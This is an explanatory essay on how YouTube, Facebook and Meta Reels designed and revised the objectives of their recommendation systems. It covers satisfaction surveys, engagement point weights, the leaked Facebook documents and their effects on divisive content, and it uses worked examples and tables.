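In 2015 YouTube's staff noticed sensational, tabloid-style videos on people's homepages. Goodrow's example is "World's Worst Parents", whose thumbnail showed a baby in a pot on a stove. Three weeks after the company stopped recommending such videos, watch time was down by half a percent. After three months it had recovered and was higher than in a holdout group. In 2021 YouTube reported the gain as 0.5 percent over two and a half months.

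A loss of 0.5 percent was large to engineers who were looking for gains of 0.2 percent. An ordinary launch test of one or two weeks would probably have ended still showing a loss, and a team judged on watch time would have dropped the change. Goodrow says that YouTube kept the change because it was better for viewers and reduced clickbait.

He attributes the recovery to people looking for more satisfying videos once the gruesome ones were harder to find. If he is right, the delay was the time viewers needed to change their habits, so adding more users to the test would have made the estimate of the short-term loss more precise but would not have shortened the delay. Other effects may take longer than three months, as Facebook's two-year test with fewer quality terms suggests.

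The evidence for the tabloid result is thin. YouTube released a few rounded numbers without margins of error, and all of them come from Goodrow. The test also measured only watch time, so it shows that the demotion didn't reduce viewing in the long run, but not whether viewers were better off.

### Asking viewers what they thought

Watch time was a flawed measure because people could spend hours on videos and later feel they had wasted their time. In a 2017 Arab News report, Jim McFadden, an engineer on the recommender, described how he came to see the problem. He had watched a commencement speech by the novelist David Foster Wallace, thought it was very good, and realised that YouTube's data contained almost nothing about how much he had liked it.

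Accounts differ on when YouTube introduced satisfaction metrics. Stray puts the change in 2015. Bergen and Shaw (2019), in *YouTube Now Tracks ‘Quality Watch Time’*, report that a company spokeswoman said the algorithm began to focus on satisfaction in 2016. According to the 2017 report, YouTube added a survey-based measure to its recommendations that January. The dates may refer to different stages, since a company must collect survey answers before training a model on them. By the earliest of these dates, watch time had been the main objective for at least three years.

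In 2017 YouTube was surveying nearly 10 percent of its users. One version of the survey asked whether a video from the past week was "one of the best", "one of the worst" or something in between. Another offered five options. Only the lowest was negative, and the highest was "absolutely outstanding". Skewing the scale this way offsets people's tendency to choose the top answers.

By 2021, YouTube's surveys were asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and explain their ratings. YouTube counts time spent on a video as "valued watchtime" only if the viewer gives it four or five stars. It trains a model to predict the ratings viewers didn't give, and checks the predictions against survey responses left out of the training data.

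### How satisfaction enters the ranking

In *Recommending What Video to Watch Next*, Zhao, Hong and colleagues at Google (2019) describe the system that suggests what to watch after the current video. Several retrieval algorithms supply a few hundred candidates, and one neural network then predicts engagement (clicks and time spent watching) and satisfaction (likes, dismissals and ratings) for each. Zhao and colleagues don't explain how they collect the ratings, but Stray and Cunningham and colleagues both take them to be survey answers, which fits YouTube's own description.

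Using one network for all the predictions saves computing, but tasks that have little in common can interfere with each other if they share every layer. The researchers therefore gave the network several small sub-networks, called experts, and gave each task a gate that controls how much it draws on each expert:

representation for task k = g₁ᵏ(x) × f₁(x) + … + gₙᵏ(x) × fₙ(x)

Here x is the shared information about the viewer, the video and the context, f₁ to fₙ are the experts' outputs, and each task's gate values g sum to 1. After training, the satisfaction tasks tended to rely heavily on a small subset of experts, while some engagement tasks shared several.

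The training data have a bias that the designers must remove. People tend to click whatever is at the top of a list, partly because it is at the top. A network that learns from those clicks will conclude that the old ranking was right, which creates a feedback loop. Zhao and colleagues added a small side network that receives only the video's position and the type of device, and they split the prediction into two parts:

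log-odds of a click = usefulness (viewer, video, context) + bias (position, device)

During training, the side network can account for the advantage of a high position, so the main network doesn't have to. When the system ranks new candidates, it treats position as missing, and only the main network's part of the score differs between videos. In a live test this raised engagement by 0.24 percent, whereas feeding position directly into the main network lowered it by 0.07 percent. The correction doesn't help videos that the system has never shown.

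The last step combines the predictions into one score. Instagram's Explore adds weighted predictions together, but Zhao and colleagues used what they call weighted multiplication. They give no formula. One common form raises each prediction to a power:

score = (predicted minutes)ᵃ × (predicted satisfaction)ᵇ

Suppose video A has a predicted watch time of 10 minutes and a satisfaction score of 0.3, and video B has 6 minutes and 0.7. If the weights a and b are both 1, A scores 3.0 and B scores 4.2. If a stays at 1, B ranks higher as long as b is above about 0.6. With equal weights, multiplying means that a video with half the satisfaction needs twice the minutes to get the same score, whereas with addition a fixed number of extra minutes would be enough. The engineers tuned the weights by hand to do well on both engagement and satisfaction, so people at the company still decided how much watch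 time to trade for a better rating.

The live experiments compared networks with and without experts, at two sizes. The satisfaction metric came from viewers' actual survey ratings.

| Network | Multiplications per prediction | Change in engagement | Change in satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully shared layers, small | 3.7 million | baseline | baseline |
| Fully shared layers, large | 6.1 million | +0.10% | +1.89% |
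| Four experts | 3.7 million | +0.20% | +1.22% |
| Eight experts | 6.1 million | +0.45% | +3.07% |

Engagement and satisfaction rose together in every row, so better predictions can improve both. More than half of the largest satisfaction gain came from using a bigger network. The experiment compared ways of predicting the same set of behaviours, so it doesn't measure what viewers gained when YouTube first added satisfaction to the objective.

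### Satisfaction as a reward

A satisfaction term in the final ranking cannot help videos that retrieval has already dropped, so another Google team tried to bring satisfaction into retrieval, on a large commercial platform that it did not name. *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes a retrieval system that used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the rewards that follow its actions. Here, an action is the choice of an item to recommend, given the user's history and current context. The REINFORCE algorithm makes an item more likely to be recommended again in similar circumstances, in proportion to the reward that followed, with later rewards counting for less. A reward based only on engagement therefore trains the system to choose items for engagement alone.

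The team first checked that surveys added information. In more than two million interactions that had survey answers, people who gave higher ratings had usually finished more of the item. But people who had finished the same proportion gave very different ratings, so the team could not infer their satisfaction from viewing behaviour alone.

The system needs a reward for every interaction, but only roughly one in several thousand has a survey answer, because asking about every item would annoy people and only about 2 percent of surveys get a response. Adding only those answers to the reward would barely change what the system learned, so the team trained a model to impute the missing ones by estimating what each person would have said.

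The imputation model is an extra branch of the recommendation network that estimates the probability that a user would give an item four or five stars. It uses the network's existing descriptions of users and items, which come from the much larger set of engagement data, but its own training doesn't change them. Most of the survey answers were positive, so a model could do well by predicting that everyone likes everything. To prevent this, the researchers gave negative answers three to five times the weight of positive ones during training, then rescaled the predictions to match the true proportions. They trained the recommender on engagement alone until the imputation model was good enough to use.

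Such a model may be worse at telling items apart than its overall accuracy suggests. In their offline tests, predictions based only on the user's history and context were as accurate as those based only on the item, and combining both was more accurate still. Knowing that someone tends to give high ratings improves accuracy, but it doesn't help to choose between two videos for that person.

The reward for an item is its engagement multiplied by its imputed satisfaction. Simple multiplication reduced unsatisfying engagement but did not significantly increase satisfying engagement. It worked better to set the reward to zero when the predicted probability of satisfaction was below 0.75, however long the person watched. The table shows the effect on three hypothetical videos, with engagement measured in minutes watched.

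| Video | Minutes watched | Predicted satisfaction | Simple product | Product with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.70 | 7.0 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 0.80 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| C | 4 | 0.95 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

Simple multiplication narrows the gaps but leaves A with the highest reward. With the threshold, A gets no reward and B ranks first. However, a small prediction error near 0.75 can remove an item's whole reward.

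The live experiment ran for over a month on randomly assigned users. Engagement counted as satisfying rose by 0.23 percent, and unsatisfying engagement fell by 0.93 percent. Likes rose by 0.53 percent, dislikes fell by 1.11 percent, and dismissals fell by 3.03 percent, although the team had not trained the imputation model on any of these. The effects are small, but the team changed only one of several sources of candidates and left the final ranking to another model.

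The satisfaction measure in these results is a prediction, because real survey answers were too scarce. The team used a second model, with different inputs and a different design, to predict which engagement was satisfying. Both models learn from survey answers, so they could share the same errors. The real answers also improved, which is reassuring. Five-star ratings rose 0.48 percent and one- and two-star ratings fell 1.89 percent, though the team did not report whether those changes were statistically significant.

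A response rate of 2 percent also weakens the usual argument for surveys. Although the platform chooses at random whom to ask, users decide whether to answer, and Christakopoulou and colleagues suspect that they answer more often about items they loved. Giving extra weight to negative answers corrects for their small number, but it cannot recover the opinions of people who ignored the question and were displeased in ways that respondents were not.

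In 2025, Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues presented this work at ECML PKDD, a European machine-learning conference, in *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction*. They again aimed to align the whole sequence of a user's interactions with the user's satisfaction. The method, threshold and live results are the same as in the earlier paper, so the two papers count as one experiment. Nobody has yet published an independent replication on another platform.

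### Satisfied viewers of false videos

Satisfaction surveys can also promote misinformation. If a viewer rates a video claiming the moon landing was faked as one of the best of the week, YouTube recommends it more widely. Goodrow conceded this in 2017, saying that people report satisfaction with "quite a variety of things". The survey reaches only people who watched the video, and most of them chose it. Becca Lewis, a Stanford researcher, made a similar point to Bergen and Shaw about Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accuse of promoting white supremacy. Its five most recent videos had over 30 times as many likes as dislikes.

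YouTube's remedy relied on human evaluators rather than viewers' ratings. The evaluators judge whether videos are accurate, misleading or potentially harmful, and YouTube uses a model to extend their judgements to the whole site. The company demotes videos that come close to breaking its rules, even when their viewers are satisfied. It says this policy, which began in 2019, led to a 70 percent drop in US watch time on such videos from recommendations of channels people did not subscribe to. In the terms of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, accuracy was an attribute missing from the objective, and satisfaction surveys were a poor way to detect that it was missing.

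### What YouTube discloses

YouTube's current description of its recommender, *Recommendations*, lists satisfaction surveys, viewing behaviour, likes, dislikes and subscriptions among the system's signals. In an interview that PPC Land reported in September 2026, Todd Beaupré, who directs growth and discovery at YouTube, described the aim as long-term value to the user, which the company judges by whether people return and find the site worthwhile. Surveys help because a viewer may keep watching a video in the hope of something that never comes.

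Beaupré said that no signal has a fixed weight, and that each signal's importance varies between people and over time for the same person. Watch time may be more informative on a television, and likes on a phone, where they are easier to give. This may be consistent with the hand-tuned weights of 2019, because a fixed formula applied to personal predictions can also make a signal matter more for one viewer than another.

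Beaupré also described a case where the signals conflict. Viewers complain in surveys about seeing the same recommendation too often, so YouTube tested a limit of eight appearances per video. But people sometimes click on a later appearance, which complicates the case for a limit. He did not give the result of the test.

Critics have objected that outsiders can't tell what YouTube means by satisfaction or whether it has increased. Stray wrote in 2020 that the company had not explained which aspects of well-being mattered to it or why satisfaction was a good proxy for them. Bergen and Shaw reported that YouTube was already using a metric called "quality watch time" while still deciding how to define quality, and that the company declined to comment on the metric. Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, complained that YouTube used its own data to dispute outside research on harmful recommendations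 but refused to share that data.

YouTube has partly answered this by defining valued watchtime specifically enough for an outsider to understand. It defends not publishing a formula by saying that the system learns from more than 80 billion signals and changes constantly. In a Los Angeles trial over social media addiction, a lawyer confronted Goodrow with the old goal of a billion hours a day, and Goodrow testified that YouTube "is not designed to maximize time" (Dawn, February 2026). The company has appealed the verdict (Huamani, 2026, *YouTube appeals verdict, argues it isn’t a social media platform*).

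The system's complexity is a fair reason not to publish a single formula, but it doesn't explain why YouTube hasn't published results. YouTube could do so without revealing how to manipulate the ranking. It could report the share of watch time that viewers rate four or five stars, how that share has changed since 2015, and how closely its model predicts survey answers held out of its training data.

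## Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" objective

In January 2018 Facebook changed the goal of its News Feed, the list of posts people see when they open the site. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told product teams to focus on helping people have more "meaningful social interactions" instead of showing them relevant content. He said this would be good for people's well-being. Facebook had surveyed users first, as YouTube had, but it mainly used the surveys to decide how many points a comment or a share was worth, whereas YouTube trained a model to predict how each viewer would rate each video.

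Outsiders know more about this revision than about YouTube's because Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed a large set of internal documents to US regulators and Congress in 2021. Most are posts and comment threads from the company's internal network. Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece* cautions that anyone there could write about anything, often with little context. The documents are therefore better evidence of what staff measured and proposed than of why executives made their decisions. The public record is also incomplete. In *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin released 37 files but withheld two parts of the series that explains the new metric.

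### From well-being to points

The reasoning began with research on social media and well-being. In Facebook's December 2017 post *Hard Questions*, two company researchers reviewed academic work and concluded that social media's effect on well-being depends on how people use it. Interacting with people they care about can be beneficial, while passively scrolling may make them feel worse. One review the researchers relied on was more cautious about the benefit, stating that when active use predicts well-being, it seems to do so by creating social capital and a feeling of connection.

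A month later Zuckerberg wrote that stronger relationships improve well-being, then stated the new goal in terms of interactions. Mosseri (2018), in *Bringing People Closer Together*, explained that Facebook would predict which posts people would want to discuss with their friends and rank those higher. The company told investors that it would count the interactions people reported as meaningful, using a panel of thousands whom it asked about the most meaningful content they had seen. Stray inferred from these public statements that Facebook had trained a model to predict meaningful interactions as users defined them.

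The leaked documents describe a simpler method. According to an internal note from December 2017, recounted in Metz's CNN report *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, staff chose the weights in a little over a month. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also analysed experiments in which some posts received slightly more likes or comments than usual, to estimate how many more original posts people would write in response.

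This second source of evidence concerns a different goal, keeping users from leaving. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and people had been writing fewer original posts for years. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that staff feared users might eventually leave. Weighting comments by how much they encourage their recipients to post again addresses that fear, whether or not the recipients find the comments meaningful.

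Metz gives the points for the first half of 2018:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment counted as significant if it had at least five different tokens (roughly, words). A message or reshare could also qualify by including a photo or video. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number that depended on the relationship between the two people, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. Hagey and Horwitz report the same values for likes, reactions and significant comments, but different values for event replies.

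The survey supported some of these choices better than others. People said that whom they interacted with mattered more than how, which justified the relationship multipliers. But many put a low value on having their posts reshared, and a reshare without text still counted five times as much as a like. Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society objected that, judging by the note, Facebook hadn't asked people about the content of posts or comments.

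By then the objective was several steps removed from well-being. Facebook treated active use as a proxy for well-being, interactions that people called meaningful as a proxy for active use, and any comment of five words as a proxy for a meaningful interaction. It used the points to measure whether teams were succeeding, and used predictions of the same interactions to order the posts in each feed.

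### How the points reward an argument

In the autumn of 2018, Jonah Peretti, who ran the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about the success of one of his company's posts. The post, "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. Many of the commenters were criticising BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race.

Suppose every comment had five different words, every share had no added text, and no relationship multiplier applied. The comments would earn 16,000 × 30 = 480,000 points and the shares 13,000 × 5 = 65,000, for a total of 545,000. A post that received only likes would need 545,000 of them to match it. If all the interactions were between strangers, the total would still be 163,500. The score would be the same whether the commenters were pleased or furious.

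The same weights affect a person's feed before that person has done anything, because Facebook applies them to predicted interactions. A 2 percent predicted chance of a significant comment adds 0.02 × 30 = 0.6 points, as much as a 60 percent chance of a like. A post that most friends would enjoy without commenting can therefore rank below one that a few of them would feel compelled to dispute.

### What Facebook measured after the change

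The company publicised a fall of about 5 percent in time spent on Facebook, or 50 million hours a day, in the last quarter of 2017. Stray took this as a sign that the new objective had enough weight to alter what people saw. However, the company attributed the fall to changes in video recommendations and other quality changes that quarter, and it didn't announce the new News Feed ranking until 11 January 2018. The fall shows that Facebook was willing to give up some viewing time, but it can't measure the effect of a ranking system introduced afterwards.

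Internal results were good for the business at first. Hagey and Horwitz report that in tests in August 2018, the new ranking slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of daily users, though time on the platform fell. According to a November 2019 note described by Metz, the ranking also increased revenue and time spent looking at the News Feed. The two findings on time spent may differ because the first covers the whole platform and the second only the feed.

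The benefits varied by country and didn't last. In April 2018 staff found that the metric was reducing the number of people in India who used Facebook daily on Android phones. By the end of September the company had identified 11 countries where it combined the metric with more video. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimising for meaningful interactions no longer increased the number of visits.

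The change had much smaller effects on users' reported experience. In a 2018 holdout test that Cunningham and colleagues cite, it raised the number of people giving the highest satisfaction rating by 0.5 percent. According to a 2019 document, the effects were barely significant or not significant for satisfaction with the feed, its relevance and whether it showed important people. Repeated surveys in the summer of 2018 also found that many users thought the quality of their feeds had declined.

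Facebook also tested the original justification directly. It surveyed 100,000 people, comparing those who had the new ranking with a group kept off it for six months, and found no difference in general well-being.

Such a result can't rule out a small effect. The experiment, like others on individual users, also misses changes in what people post. If publishers wrote angrier posts to suit the new ranking, both groups would see some of them, so the comparison would miss part of the harm. It could also miss benefits if more comments from friends encouraged people in both groups to post.

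### How publishers and parties adapted

Peretti told Facebook that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". He said that junk science, disturbing news and gross images were doing well, while self-care articles and animal stories struggled. He had a stake in the matter, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13 percent in the first half of 2018. But Facebook's researchers investigated the complaint, and in November 2018 one of them found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments. The same was true of 13 other popular publishers and domains.

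Political parties described a similar pressure. In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated its share of negative posts had risen from half to 80 percent because of the new algorithm. Parties in Spain said harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement and that they used them despite trying not to. The researchers heard comparable complaints from Taiwan and India. Nieman Lab (2021) described a 2019 report that articles on divisive topics such as abortion and guns had risen after the change and that "angry" reactions dominated many pages.

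These accounts are good evidence that people who posted for a living believed the ranking rewarded hostility and changed their behaviour accordingly, but weaker evidence of how much hostility the ranking caused. A party may blame an algorithm for a campaign it would have run anyway, and negative comments could correlate with clicks under many ranking systems. In Spain, the security firm Constella Intelligence counted 43 percent more insults and threats on public political pages over 15 months. But that period began in late 2017, before the ranking change, with clashes over Catalan independence that would have produced insults on their own.

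*Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) explains with a small model why it would not be enough for readers to learn to ignore publishers who exploit their attention. Tom Cunningham is a former data scientist at Meta and the first author of the workshop paper. In his model, honest publishers run only true headlines, and dishonest ones run whatever attracts clicks. A reader sees how appealing a headline is, measured by a number s, but can't tell which kind of publisher wrote it. Clicking is worth s if the publisher is honest and nothing otherwise.

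In equilibrium, all headlines below some level of appeal κ are true. Above it, the model implies that the share of false ones is

share false = 1 − κ / s

In the model, a headline whose appeal s exceeds κ is true with probability κ/s, so a headline with appeal 2κ is false half the time and one with appeal 4κ is false three quarters of the time. The expected value of a click is s × κ/s = κ for both, so readers have no reason to prefer either. If some level of appeal offered readers more, dishonest publishers would switch to it until the advantage disappeared. Readers become sceptical, but the most appealing headlines remain the least reliable, and readers would be better off if the platform also ranked by quality. The model is about clicks rather than comments, but the parties adapted in the same way when they chose attacks that spread widely.

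Reshares made the incentive stronger. Facebook's researchers wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent" among reshared posts. Part of the formula, which staff called downstream MSI (meaningful social interactions), ranked a post higher if people further down a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it. A post could therefore appear near the top of someone's feed partly because it was likely to provoke a response from strangers several reshares away.

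### The "good for the world" survey

In 2020 Facebook asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world. Users rated the posts that reached the most people worse than average, an example of the extremal form of Goodhart's law. These ratings look like independent confirmation from users that the ranking was promoting the wrong things.

According to Cunningham, platforms often test several wordings of a survey question and choose one by comparing the answers with their internal measures of quality and sensitive content. He gives "good for the world" as an example of the awkward questions that result. If Facebook kept the question because people's answers agreed with its measures of bad content, later agreement between the two is partly a result of that choice and is weaker as independent evidence. Facebook also had a reason to want such a question, because a survey lets a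 company demote political posts without appearing to judge them itself. Cunningham writes that in 2020 managers told News Feed engineers to avoid words such as "quality" and "trust" and to refer only to what users preferred.

Users' answers were informative enough to train a model that predicted which posts people would consider bad for the world. According to the New York Times' *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (2020), the company used these predictions to demote such posts. The first version reduced objectionable content, but people opened Facebook less often. The team then tested a weaker demotion, which left more of that content in feeds without reducing visits, and the company approved it.

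### The company's reply

Facebook defended the change in *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, a memo to staff from October 2021, shortly before Haugen appeared on television. The company said that internal and external research had driven the change, and that meaningful contact with friends and family was better for people's well-being. It conceded that people would now see more posts from a "rogue uncle" with extreme views. But it argued that polarisation had been growing in the United States for decades before social media, and had fallen in several countries where social media use was high. It added that divisive material also circulated on messaging apps with no ranking.

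These are reasonable objections to the claim that Facebook is the main cause of political division. In their memos, staff mostly made a narrower claim, that the new objective gave publishers and parties a reason to post more divisive material. The argument about national trends doesn't address that claim. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, came closer to addressing it when he told the Journal that people will exploit any optimisation in some way and that the company had an integrity team to find and reduce such problems. A spokeswoman told Metz that the change was not a "sea change", because Facebook had already ranked by likes, comments and shares, and that the company had tested three versions before launch.

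### Changing the weight of anger

The record of repairs is most complete for the "angry" emoji, one of five reactions that Facebook had added alongside the like button. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, a Washington Post investigation, followed its weight through the documents:

| Date | Angry reaction | Other emoji reactions |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
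| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, first cut | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 | "Love" and "sad" rise to 2 |

Facebook set the original weight on the assumption that a stronger reaction meant a more valuable post, but users didn't always mean that. Zuckerberg once told a user that people could click "angry" to show they disliked something, although the formula would then show them more of it. According to an internal note, people in Myanmar took "haha" on a serious post as an insult.

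By 2019 data scientists had found that angry reactions were much more frequent on political misinformation, toxic political posts and anti-vaccine content. Staff proposed lower weights that July, but the company rejected a worldwide change at the last minute. One employee later attributed the decision to caution, writing that the company did not want to treat different emotions differently. The argument that finally persuaded the company included research showing that people disliked receiving angry reactions on their own posts. A document that Metz quotes shows that staff also discussed with the communications department whether a weight of 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public.

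After Facebook cut the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero, company data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, "disturbing" content and graphic violence, and were just as active as before. Because these results followed a change to the weights, they are some of the best evidence that the weights had been promoting harmful posts. They don't fully isolate the effect of the "angry" reaction, because around the same time Facebook raised the weights of "love" and "sad" and stopped counting single-character comments, which people had used to push posts up the feed.

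The magazine Reason objected to the Post's emphasis on anger. Users clicked "love" about 11 billion times a week and "angry" only 429 million times, so with equal weights "love" contributed about 25 times as many points. That comparison is correct for the whole site, but ranking compares individual posts. In 2017, a thousand "angry" reactions gave a post 5,000 points no matter how many "love" reactions other posts received, and the "angry" clicks were concentrated on the kinds of posts the company was trying to reduce.

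Facebook also demoted harmful posts after scoring them, but this could fail when a post's score was very high. Merrill and Oremus report that a typical post scored in the hundreds, while a few scored as high as a billion because the formula had no upper limit. Halving a score of a billion leaves 500 million, which is still enough to put the post at the top of the feed. Cutting scores by a fixed fraction works only if the original scores stay within a reasonable range.

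### Removing comments and shares from political ranking

In spring 2020 Facebook stopped using the downstream part of the formula for political and health posts, after early tests showed that this reduced false content. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then proposed extending the change to other content. According to her April 2020 memo, Zuckerberg was open to a test but said "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Staff considered that same metric responsible for the harm.

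This is in tension with the company's statement to the Senate a year later that it would not consider a team successful if its changes raised engagement but also increased problematic content (Facebook, 2021). Both statements could be true of how the company assessed its teams in general, but Stepanov's memo concerns a specific ranking decision.

Limiting the repair to certain topics also had a technical weakness, because staff wrote that the classifier needed to recognise political posts missed many of them in countries at risk of violence. Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal announcement, describes a month-long test in most of the highest-risk countries outside the United States. One group of users would have the downstream prediction removed for all posts, a second would see posts demoted when they came through long chains of reshares, and a third would see fast-moving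 reshares slowed down. These groups and the control group each had 1 percent of users. Staff preferred these measures partly because they did not require judging individual posts. They planned to track inflammatory content and misinformation, as well as the interaction metric and the number of visits.

In 2021 the company went further for political posts, removing "all weight" from predictions that someone would comment on or share them, according to a document quoted in Cunningham and colleagues' paper. Backstrom explained that for sensitive subjects the disadvantages of engagement measures outweighed the benefits. The company made this change more than two years after the first internal warnings, and in doing so accepted that a comment on a political post means something different from a comment on a friend's photograph.

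### Asking whether a post was worth the time

In 2020 Facebook tested a possible replacement for removed signals, a model that predicted whether users would call a political post worth their time. Adding this prediction to the ranking cut views of misinformation by 12 percent during a 15-day test. The survey behind the model had not asked about accuracy, so the result suggests that people's judgements of whether a post was worthwhile contained information about its truth that their comments and shares did not.

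Fifteen days is too short to learn how publishers would respond. Publishers should find it harder to earn good survey answers by starting arguments, but the ranking used predicted answers. The title of the launch note, "Engagement-Based Worth Your Time", suggests that the predictions relied partly on engagement. If so, publishers could still influence them by attracting the right kinds of engagement. Facebook later also used negative feedback buttons to predict which posts people would dislike.

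### The group with fewer quality terms

The longest relevant experiment was Facebook's two-year test of a ranking with fewer quality terms, which staff called the minimal integrity holdout. Users in the test were more active than others after a month but less active by the end. Cunningham and colleagues take the one-month result from a leaked document and the final result from a book by Jeff Horwitz, and they don't give the size of the later decline.

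Merrill and Oremus describe an experiment in which Facebook turned off safety measures for a group of users, who saw more misinformation, low-quality posts and "sexual/shocking" content. Meta defends such tests as a way to learn what its protections achieve.

Cunningham's account suggests that reducing bad content improves retention only in some cases. Clickbait disappoints the person who clicks on it, so reducing it tends to increase retention. Sensitive content, which for him includes abuse and extremely partisan politics, often attracts people and keeps them coming back, so demoting it often reduces retention. The first "bad for the world" test fits this description, but the change to the angry reaction doesn't, since activity stayed the same. A company that waited two years for retention data might therefore find a commercial reason to remove clickbait but not hostility.

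### The objective by 2025 and 2026

Facebook did not return to the ranking it had before 2018. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, written after the leaks, still described the feed's main objective as meaningful social interactions, measured as a weighted average of likes, reactions, reshares and comments. As of March 2026, Meta's description of Facebook's ranking includes predictions about comments and conversations, along with surveys on whether posts are worth people's time. The surveys have thus become a regular part of the objective, but Meta doesn't publish how much weight they get relative to predicted comments.

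*Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) examined almost 7.9 billion reactions to posts by news organisations and found that news became less visible over those years. The study used reactions as a stand-in for views. Its sample included reliable outlets as well as poor ones, so a correction aimed at divisive politics may also have reduced the reach of good reporting. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would again treat political posts from accounts people follow much like other posts.

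Facebook used a different survey for Reels, its short videos. PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* reports that in January 2026 Meta described a ranking model trained on viewers' answers about whether videos matched their interests.

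## Surveys of viewers' interests on Facebook Reels and Kuaishou

Facebook Reels used to infer a viewer's interests from likes, watch time and rules of thumb. When Meta surveyed viewers, they confirmed only 48.3 percent of the videos that its rules had picked as good matches. In January 2026 Meta described a replacement, the User True Interest Survey model, which learns from viewers' survey answers. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform with hundreds of millions of daily users, published a method with a similar aim the same month. Both companies evaluated their new rankings partly with the same kind of survey they had used for training.

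### From one question to a ranking

Each day Meta picks a random share of viewing sessions and asks one question in the feed: "To what extent does this video match your interests?" People answer on a scale from 1 to 5, and Meta collects thousands of answers a day. Its research found that a good match depends on audio, production style and mood as well as topic.

Meta then weights the answers, because people who respond differ from people who don't. Suppose a platform asks 10,000 keen viewers and 10,000 reluctant ones whether a video matched their interests. Among the keen viewers, 4 percent answer, and 80 percent of those say yes. Among the reluctant viewers, 1 percent answer, and 40 percent of those say yes. Unweighted, 360 of the 500 answers are yes, or 72 percent. If each keen viewer's answer counts for 25 people and each reluctant viewer's for 100, the estimate falls to 60 percent.

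Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, tested this kind of weighting at TikTok. They trained one model to predict who would submit a survey, then used its predictions to weight the answers used to train a second model. Given one video that a viewer disliked and one that a viewer didn't, the weighted model gave the disliked video the higher "dislike" score 77 percent of the time, up from 74 percent. For the quarter of cases where an answer was least likely, the figure rose from 71 to 85.5 percent. Weighting relies on the assumption that reluctant viewers who answer resemble those who don't. It also doesn't correct for people who tap an answer at random, which Yu and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

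Meta next reduces each answer to yes or no, which removes some of the noise in how people use a five-point scale. It then trains a small model to predict a yes from the main ranking model's existing predictions, such as the chance of a like, and some features of the viewer and the video. A few thousand answers a day are enough to train a small model to combine existing predictions, though they would be too few to train a large network from scratch. As with Facebook's earlier "worth your time" predictions, publishers may be able to raise the score by attracting the kinds of engagement that predict a yes.

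In late ranking, the survey model's prediction is one more input to the value function, which modestly boosts videos with high predicted interest and demotes those with low predicted interest. In retrieval, Meta uses the survey data to reorder each person's interest profile before fetching candidates, and trains some retrieval models to imitate the survey model's predictions.

### How much a weak prediction is worth

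Meta compared the survey model with its old rules on viewers' real answers:

| | Old rules | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (share of all predictions that were right) | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision (share of predicted matches that were real) | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall (share of real matches that it found) | 45.4% | 66.1% |

These figures imply that about 39 percent of the answers were yes. Always guessing "no" would therefore have been right 61 percent of the time, slightly more often than the old rules. The survey model was right about 11 percentage points more often than always guessing "no".

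The usual standard is lower. One platform reported a correlation of about 0.2 at the 2024 workshop. If predictions and viewers' answers follow a joint normal distribution with that correlation, the top 1 percent of videos by prediction have predictions averaging 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, but viewers' answers about them average only 0.2 × 2.67 = 0.53 standard deviations above the mean, and about 29 percent of those answers are below it.

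Meta's figures imply that the correlation between predicted and actual yes-or-no answers rose from about 0.14 to 0.41. Reducing scores to yes or no lowers their correlation, so these numbers aren't directly comparable with the 0.2 for the workshop platform's typical model. If the answers came from applying cutoffs to scores with a joint normal distribution, the correlations between those scores would be roughly 0.23 and 0.60. On that assumption, the old rules were about as good as the workshop platform's typical model, and the new model is far better.

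| Correlation | Average real answer in the top 1% by prediction | Share of those answers below the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.53 | 29% |
| 0.41 | 1.09 | 12% |
| 0.60 | 1.60 | 3% |

The correlations in the table overstate how accurate the predictions would be in a working feed. Part of each correlation reflects only which people tend to give high ratings. The candidate videos that reach the last stage are also more alike than videos in general, so they are harder to tell apart. Yu and colleagues wanted to measure accuracy within each person's feed, but too few people had answered about several videos, so they used likes, dislikes and reports instead. Several platforms also told Cunningham and colleagues that the same survey model was more accurate for some kinds of content than others, giving cats and politics as the example.

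### The wording decides what the ranking favours

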